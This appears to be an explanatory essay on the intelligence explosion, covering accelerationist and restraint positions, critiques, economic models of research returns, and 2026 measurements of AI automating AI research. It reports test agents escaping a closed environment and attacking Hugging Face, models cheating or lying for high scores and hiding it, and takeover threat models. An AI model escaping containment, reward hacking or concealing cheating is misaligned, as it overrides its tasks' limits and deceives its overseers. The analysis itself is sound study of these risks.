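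By 2026 the word "singularity" was in common use. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both declared in July that the singularity was under way. A few days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with the two men, pointing out that the agents were pursuing a task people had set them and that OpenAI could still shut them down.

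The word "superintelligence" has since lost even more of its meaning, and the White House has evidently adopted Bostrom's term without his argument. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order announced in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes. For the time being the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, which, taken literally, includes spam filters. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress could enact.

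### Successors and accelerationists

People who take superintelligence seriously are deeply divided over what to do about it. One group follows Moravec in hoping that machines will inherit the world. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument he witnessed at a party between Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Page defended digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk asked how he could be sure that it would not destroy everything people care about, Page called him a "speciesist". Page ran Google when it bought DeepMind, and Hodson considers him DeepMind's most important sympathiser at Google.

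The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who helped to lead DeepMind's laboratory in Canada, gave a similar argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop AI development, and that researchers will sooner or later discover how intelligence works. He expected them to continue past the human level, and the most intelligent beings eventually to gain the most power. He concluded that succession by machines is inevitable and that people should feel free to regard the machines as their offspring.

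The first of these claims could stop being true, since governments have sometimes agreed to ban a weapon. Even if all four are true, they support only the prediction. A parent can usually hope to pass on some values to a child, but a machine trained to score well on tests might share none of its makers' values.

Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, tries to derive the missing value judgement from physics. Its best-known founder, Guillaume Verdon, argues that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and that people should therefore speed up the growth of technology and intelligence. In an early statement of principles, the movement disclaimed any particular loyalty to biological life. But a physical tendency is not a reason to promote it. For example, a forest fire releases energy faster than a living forest does, but few people would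 start a fire for that reason.

The investor Marc Andreessen brought accelerationism to a larger audience with his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), in which he urged people to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. He also wrote that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a time listed "TESCREAList", from Torres's own label for this family of beliefs, though Andreessen may have meant it as a joke.

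Andreessen's argument resembles Yudkowsky's early case for haste, and the obvious reply is Bostrom's arithmetic of delay. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay in building a machine that could end all death would mean some 600 million deaths. If rushing raised the chance of killing everyone alive by ten percentage points, it would mean over 800 million deaths on average, even without counting future generations. If it raised the chance by only five points, rushing would be worth it by this measure. Accelerationists and their opponents therefore disagree largely about the size of the risk.

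Others hope people will keep up with the machines. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that people will need other breakthroughs to keep their grip on the world. He expects one of them to be the "accelerated fusion of man and machine", which is Vinge's idea of intelligence amplification put to a more urgent purpose.

### The calls for restraint

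Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a complete halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They pointed out that AI companies train their systems rather than writing them line by line. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the system's preferences from those numbers. Training for one thing can also produce a preference for another. For example, natural selection favored people who ate energy-rich food, which gave humans a liking for sweetness, but humans later invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to pursue equally unforeseen preferences and to use up everything people need to live.

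Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty against building a superintelligence. It would require monitoring of anyone with more computing power than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024, and countries would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The sucralose example shows that a selection process can miss its target, but not that every miss would be fatal. Engineers, unlike natural selection, can look for mistakes and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mistake in a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again, which applies Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn in a new setting.

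In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, were among the first to sign. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the institute's president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that handing AI research over to AI was probably the worst idea in history.

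A week before that article appeared, Amodei had published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. He did not ask for a ban. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can let evaluators in without falling behind its rivals, but it would lose much more by slowing down alone. Amodei, like Vinge before him, saw a need for everyone to act together on slowing down.

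The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further in the Hinton Lectures of November 2026. Christiano co-invented the training method that made ChatGPT possible and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He described a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people no more able to stop them than one person could stop the US military. If companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he put the chance at roughly even. He admitted that he had no model or set of similar cases to support this estimate.

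Christiano's reasons mostly concerned how existing systems behave. Training rewards a model for high scores, and models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When researchers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to hide it better. He thought the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost like a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not regard people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Jackson had stressed the same two differences to explain why the incident was not a singularity. The two men agree fairly closely about what happened, but Christiano is asking how much would have to change for it to become a catastrophe.

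Christiano is alarmed even though he doesn't accept Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden leap. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would probably be slow, meaning that the world economy would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Even a takeoff that is slow by this definition could be far too fast for most governments.

Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes for himself, disagrees with much of the movement for restraint. In the Hyperdimensional post that distinguished weak recursion from strong, he supports laws to keep people in control of AI development, along with outside evaluators and compulsory reports of dangerous incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Safety researchers use AI to monitor other systems and study how they work, so a ban would hurt them too. He also fears that it would sacrifice advances in medicine. His position is reasonable as long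 as people can tell when weak recursion is turning into strong. If the change is gradual, they might notice it only afterwards.

For now, restraint is voluntary in the United States. On the day of the order on Super Intelligence, six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. Its provisions include internal controls, independent audits and a team to fix problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called this "self-policing".

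### The apocalypse and the compound

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, proposed in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Those texts divide the world into good and evil and describe believers as trapped on the evil side. They promise that a new world will soon replace this one and the faithful will enter it in better bodies. In Moravec's version, people are trapped in slow and mortal brains, and uploading their minds gives them better bodies. Geraci argued that such promises also bring robotics researchers prestige and money.

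The comparison fits Moravec well but the later Yudkowsky less well, because he expects the world to end without salvation for anyone, whereas in the ancient texts God guaranteed a happy ending. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a defence of the movement, Ozy Brennan replies differently, pointing out that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world. Brennan is in favour of religion if the word covers a community that works together for a better world.

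If people expect the singularity because they want to escape death, as Geraci's theory holds, their predicted dates should tend to fall just before they would otherwise die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever their own age. Both researchers worked at institutes concerned with superintelligence, but their result was unfavourable to their colleagues. People had been giving much the same interval for decades, which makes the forecasts look unreliable, though fear of death does not seem to be the main cause.

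The programmer Maciej Cegłowski combined the religious criticism with technical objections in a talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He began with the premises he thought Bostrom's argument needed: minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, many kinds of mind are possible besides human ones, computers can still become much faster, an artificial mind would run at their speed, and an AI would want to improve itself. He found most of these easy to accept, but they do not imply an explosion because, as in Good's paper, a premise about returns to research is missing.

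Several of Cegłowski's objections concern this gap. A brain surgeon, he argued, cannot find the part of her brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat until she is the world's best surgeon. An artificial mind might be just as densely connected and hard to improve. He also doubted that a mind could do much alone, since making a modern processor takes a whole civilisation. This objection is strong against a lone program in a basement, but weaker against AI systems in a large company, which already have access to engineers and chip suppliers. The surgeon objection has the same weakness as More's comparison with cognitive scientists, because engineers can undo a failed change to a neural network.

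Cegłowski also argued that one could dismiss the idea of superintelligence without debating its details. He imagined people in robes coming to the door to explain that a UFO will arrive in two years. They have an answer to every objection, but a sensible person notices their robes and remote compound and declines to join them. Cegłowski thought believers in superintelligence deserved similar treatment, because their idea encourages grandiosity and offers atheists the comforts of faith.

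This is decent advice for someone with no time to study the arguments, but the opening example in Idle Words counts against it. Before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists settled the question by calculating whether the reaction in nitrogen could sustain itself. They didn't need to know whether the person who raised it had grandiose tendencies. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the year after he read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, and his idea was still correct. Cegłowski would say, with some justice, that there is no comparable physics of intelligence, but that is a reason for uncertainty in both directions.

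In another version of the religious criticism, a reviewer in the online magazine The Hinternet compares Yudkowsky and Soares to the spirit-seers whom the philosopher Immanuel Kant mocked, and argues that their case makes sense only if machines will wake up and really want things. Yudkowsky and Soares say it does not matter whether a chess program "wants" to win. They are right about winning, because the program beats people either way, but no chess program tries to stop its owner from switching it off. It is an open question whether a program would need consciousness, or only a different kind of training, to pursue victory outside the game.

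### The TESCREAL argument

The most sweeping criticism comes from Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmism is nearly the same as Extropianism. Rationalists belong to the community Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

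Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. On their account, the first wave of eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and a second wave, which includes transhumanists, hopes to do so with genetic engineering and other new technology. In their abstract, reproduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they claim that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They say that the systems it builds harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability.

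Part of this history is beyond dispute. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was a committed eugenicist. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought technology would make this unimportant. Haldane had given his imagined student the same worry in 1923. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' email list in 1996. Both the ideas and the attitudes therefore persisted in at least one of the movement's most influential members.

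It is hard to show that transhumanist ideas motivate the AI companies. Transhumanists have never shared a single political outlook: Bernal was a communist and Hughes a social democrat. Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share important assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions, and nobody would predict either party's policies from those. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies. Torres has answered, in an article that DAIR links to, that accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly identical visions of the future. That may be true of the futures they hope for, but the two groups disagree about whether anyone will survive to see them.

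Brennan's most important reply is that the dispute is mainly about facts. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever either of them thinks of future generations. We can't determine which of them is right by tracing where their beliefs came from. Brennan also notes that Torres, one of the movement's fiercest critics, supports a moratorium on AI research, which is much the same policy Yudkowsky wants.

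The history is still useful for judging values. A movement that inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence may too easily assume that a more intelligent being is a better one, or that its arrival would compensate for the loss of everybody else. Page's reply to Musk suggests the danger is real. The same habit may also affect who gets a say, so when a few companies claim to act for all humanity, it is fair to ask whom their founders have in mind.

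Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument that does not depend on their claims about eugenics. They object to systems with "undefined" applications, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for, but nobody can list all the situations in which a system meant to do everything must be safe. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building systems for defined tasks. This would make testing easier, but it would not rule out recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve, for example, worked on a defined problem in matrix multiplication, and its solution shortened the training of Gemini.

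### Becker's limits

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, combines the two lines of criticism in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among Silicon Valley's billionaires. It reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies endless growth for their companies, and offers escape from every limit, including death. This explains why the idea appeals to people who own technology companies. Becker recognizes that he must also argue against the predictions themselves, since a profitable belief can still be true.

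He argues that exponential trends end, as Modis had told Kurzweil, and that even an empire in space would run out of energy surprisingly soon. If the world's energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years. But an intelligence explosion could be over in a few years, in which case the Sun's output would not determine when it ended.

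## Whether returns to research shrink too fast

An intelligence explosion might run out of easy ideas long before it ran out of energy. Allen and Greaves raised this objection about brain science, calling it the "complexity brake". Others have since applied it to research in general and to AI research in particular, and economists have tried to measure the effect.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

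In "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017), whose summary Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He said that people are currently limited by their environment, not their brains, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more.

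Chollet's second argument was that civilisation already improves itself without exploding. Scientists build on earlier science, but according to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet thought science advances at a linear pace and expected intelligence to do the same, even with help from AI.

The first argument is right about how much people owe to what earlier generations left them. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of tools. A person today can do far more than a person of 10,000 years ago with much the same brain. But this comparison holds the brain fixed and varies the surroundings. Testing Chollet's claim would require varying the brain, as Yudkowsky had done in 2008 by comparing people with chimpanzees. He returned to that comparison in MIRI's *A reply to Francois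 Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its owners almost supernatural power over their environment, and Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human.

Yudkowsky also pointed to the very fast recent improvement of Go programs. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced that October, learned without human games. After three days of playing against itself, it had overtaken the version that beat a world champion. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can simulate everything relevant to the game, whereas finding out whether a drug works requires waiting for results from patients.

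Chollet supported his case with the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "profoundly annoyed" by this, since the theorem shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. Real problems have structure that a good method can exploit. If the theorem ruled out superhuman scientists, it would also rule out human scientists who do better than worms.

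### A list of bottlenecks

In early 2011 Sandberg asked the Extropians' email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and offered seven candidates. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to answer all seven in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011). They assumed that engineers had already built a machine that could understand its own design as well as the best human researchers could. They defined an explosion as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level, even if it took a century.

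| Possible bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | A working prototype would attract money from companies and from rival governments |
| Slow experiments | Research today is short of scientists, and better scientists would find quicker experiments |
| Complexity of software | The machine could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
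| Hardware requirements | If each copy needs a supercomputer, the start will be slow, but costs will fall |
| Bandwidth | Many research problems divide into parts that need little communication |
| Delays from the speed of light | Electronics could run 1,000 times as fast as neurons before this mattered |
| Quantum effects in the brain (their own addition) | There is no evidence for them, and engineers could build quantum computers |

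Loosemore and Goertzel replied to the objection that slow experiments would limit the pace of research. They noted that laboratories complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, but not that experiments take too long. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the limits set by scientists and by experiments at the same time.

Good budgeting would explain it without coincidence. A laboratory that gets more from an extra scientist than from equipment of the same price will hire scientists until this is no longer true. A well-run laboratory is therefore short of both, and a sudden abundance of scientists would leave it short of equipment. The reply about software has a different weakness, because faster hardware depends on chip factories, which appear elsewhere on the list. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that the subject involved "irreducible uncertainty",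 but still concluded that the step from a self-understanding machine to an explosion was not open to serious doubt.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he examined the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. This would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, which few processes do. Thorstad gave several reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would be an exception: good ideas become harder to find, any step that fails to speed up holds back the rest, and physical resources run out. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the hardware and other resources that produce it, and exponential increases in computing have often produced only steady gains. He argued that Chalmers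 and Bostrom had not done enough to overcome these doubts.

Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in his working paper but "undersupported" in the version published in *Philosophical Studies*. The second word is better because his reasons show that anyone who predicts an explosion needs to provide evidence about returns. They do not establish the quantitative claim that returns fall fast enough to prevent one.

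### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They estimated the number of researchers in a field by dividing spending on research by the wage of a skilled worker. They then calculated

research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers

For computer chips, growth means fitting more transistors on a chip, and that number has doubled about every two years. Maintaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributed about one-eighteenth as much. The economists found the same pattern in every industry they examined. Clancy reviewed the debate that followed in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and found considerable agreement about the data. Steady research effort does not produce steady progress, at least when steady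 progress means growing by the same percentage each year.

The figures for chips support the idea of an intelligence explosion, although writers often cite these figures against it. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times in the same four decades or so. Each doubling of effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of the result. Suppose that the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and that a chip with twice as many transistors could run twice as many of them. Ideas would have become harder to find at the same rate, but the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Yudkowsky used the history of chips in this way in 2013 without allowing for the growing number of engineers, but his argument largely holds when that growth is included.

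Chips are a favorable example, though, because they improved far faster than almost anything else. A denser chip is also useless to a research program until somebody has built a factory to make it. In a field where output doubled once while research effort doubled four times, the same kind of loop would soon fade. Bloom and colleagues established that ideas are getting harder to find, but not that this is happening too fast for an explosion.

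In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy as a whole was approaching a singularity. He reasoned that the outcome depends on whether information and computing can replace ordinary inputs such as labour. If they can, computing should take over a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and growth should speed up. If people always need the ordinary inputs as well, those inputs become the bottleneck, and cheap computing ends up as a small part of total costs. Nordhaus looked for signs of the first case, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Most were absent, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

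These tests are good evidence that computers had not transformed economic growth by the 2010s. They are less useful as an early warning, because a feedback loop inside a few AI companies might run for some time before it affected national statistics.

### Doublings for each doubling

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) applied the economists' method to AI software. They asked what would happen if AI systems took over all AI research while the number of computers stayed fixed. Better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then improve the software further. The answer depends on a quantity they called r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so each doubling takes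 as much work as everything before it.

Suppose the first doubling of effort takes 12 months, doubling software performance doubles the research workforce, and the workforce grows only at the end of each stage.

- If r is 2, the first stage doubles performance twice, which makes the workforce four times as large. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long, 6 months. The one after that takes 3 months, and the whole infinite series fits into two years.
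- If r is ½, the first stage makes the workforce only 1.41 times as large. Twice the work then takes about 17 months, the next stage 24 months and the one after that 34. Software keeps improving, but ever more slowly.

At r = 1, growth in the workforce exactly offsets growth in difficulty, and every stage takes 12 months. In the notation of the basic growth model, p = 2 − 1/r, so r = 1 corresponds to p = 1 and the two thresholds are the same. A value slightly above 1 produces a mild explosion. If r is 1.2, each stage is only 13% shorter than the last, and the series takes nearly eight years to reach its limit.

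Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had recently improved in several areas of computing with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research might produce far better ones within months.

Estimates of r for today's AI vary widely because researchers disagree about how fast the software improves. They usually measure improvement by the fall in computing needed to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates and reported that the staff of leading AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year. The table converts these figures into values of r. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

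| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | r if research effort triples each year | r if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pre-training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

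The threshold of 1 lies well inside this range. The higher estimates cover more of the process, which is a reason to prefer them, but they depend on guesses about how much computing power companies have used since 2024. The conversion also assumes that software progress and research effort have both grown at steady rates, which was roughly true in the past but would stop being true if an explosion began.

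### More researchers, the same computers

Eth and Davidson measured research effort by counting people. But AI companies also bought far more computers in those years, and researchers need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its products and about 90% for experiments and other development. If growth in computing caused part of the past progress, counting only people overstates their contribution, and r would be lower once the supply of computers stopped growing.

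How much lower depends on whether researchers can substitute for experiments. Let L be the research workforce and K the computing available for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start, with equal weight on each. Economists often write the combined effort as

R = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes R = √(L × K), so 100 times as many researchers with the same computers produce 10 times the effort. There is no ceiling. When ρ is negative, there is one. At ρ = −1, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the effort, and a software explosion would be over almost before it started. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the original effort, which leaves room for a great deal of acceleration before the shortage of computers stops it.

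In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily computing can replace researchers. They looked at what companies do when computing becomes cheaper relative to salaries. If companies shift their spending heavily towards computing, the two are good substitutes. Researchers and computing looked like substitutes if small experiments are enough, but like complements if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

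Eth and Davidson accepted that scarce computing and the months needed to train each new model would slow progress. But they argued that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for experiments and training, so the same computers could run more of them. This is right as long as researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models as large as the latest ones, the bigger experiments will use up the savings. The table of estimates gives some reason for concern, because efficiency gains for small models differ from those for the largest ones, and a method that helps one may do little for the other.

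A company could settle much of this question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in such a trial to save money. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers, or both.

### How strong is the loop now?

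The model behind r begins when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to know whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating while people still do much of the work. They multiplied three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

1. The return to research, which is r. They used a value of about 1, on the assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year.
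2. The effect of more efficient software on AI capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4½ points.
3. The effect of capability on research. Each additional point has to make AI research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, they put the actual figure since the arrival of coding agents at about 9%.

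Doubling software efficiency roughly doubles research productivity at 15% a point, but raises it by only about half at 9%. At 9%, the product of the three quantities is about 0.6, so the acceleration would die out unless companies kept adding people and computers.

This is far from proving that no explosion is coming. The 9% rests on engineers' self-reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. The result is also very sensitive to r. If r is 2.1, based on the highest estimate of software progress, the product is 1.2 and the loop already sustains itself. But research effort may have begun to grow much faster, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of the team wrote in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems,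 that they found none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the one before. They also fitted an economic model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, this makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

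Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.7. Naam expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but he thinks returns would still diminish at every step and a runaway process would need a major conceptual breakthrough. He admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

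In a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam disputes the assumption in models like Forethought's that more AI researchers means more research effort, even if they are copies of one program. He reports that in experiments so far, running more agents in parallel solves problems faster, but with sharply diminishing gains in how difficult a problem they can solve. Copies that get stuck at the same point would therefore contribute less than the same number of human researchers. The experiments he charts use about a hundred of today's agents working together, and he extrapolates from them to a billion. They may be a poor guide to later systems that divide up their work better.

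Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, takes the opposite view of what AI researchers would be like. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He adds that an AI works about ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, so each one would do some 50 times as much work in a week. Progress would therefore be very fast at first. But a larger workforce speeds up progress only once unless the improvements it finds keep enlarging it, so Patel's multiplier cannot be used to determine whether r is above or below 1.

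His comparison with mathematics also fits some parts of AI research better than others. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects agents to do well at adjusting the instructions and tools around a model, where tests are quick and cheap. Pre-training is harder for them because finding out whether a change works at full scale can take a lot of time and money. Progress might therefore come in spurts, each ending when the parts that AI cannot yet improve make up most of the cost.

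Progress might even keep accelerating inside AI research with little effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most work in the economy requires. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that large gains in mathematics and coding carry over to most other jobs. In 2008 he had similarly doubted that a few deep insights would be enough. Money could partly reconnect AI research with the wider economy. If more capable AI earns more, companies can buy more computers and data, and this economic loop might keep progress accelerating even where software alone would not. It would run more slowly than a software loop, because finding customers and building chip factories and power stations takes time.

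Much of this disagreement persists because AI companies have not published the relevant figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much these companies spend on running AI systems to do research, compared with what they spend on people and experiments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how fast research effort is growing, and both numbers in the ratio r remain uncertain.

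## AI systems doing AI research: what has been measured

In 2026, AI companies published figures on how much their models contributed to AI research, and outside researchers began to check them. The figures can look contradictory because some measure the amount of code, others the difficulty of tasks, and a few how quickly new models improve.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI Builds Itself*, that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared program) in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024.

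Code is only one part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from the increase in code how much a researcher's total effective output had risen. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before 2025, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked his mathematics but a second person had not.

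A rough calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. If research output is the square root of the product of code and all other work, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If the AI's code is so long-winded that only half of it is as useful as before, the factor falls to √4, or 2.

Anthropic's second measure, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September Anthropic put this share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. A constant bias in Claude's favour would not explain such a rise, but outsiders have no independent ratings to compare with Anthropic's.

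OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

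### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR (2026) had already judged in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it.

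Anthropic then gave METR much more to work with. METR staff carried out a new assessment at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

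Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

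METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the test scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. They rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

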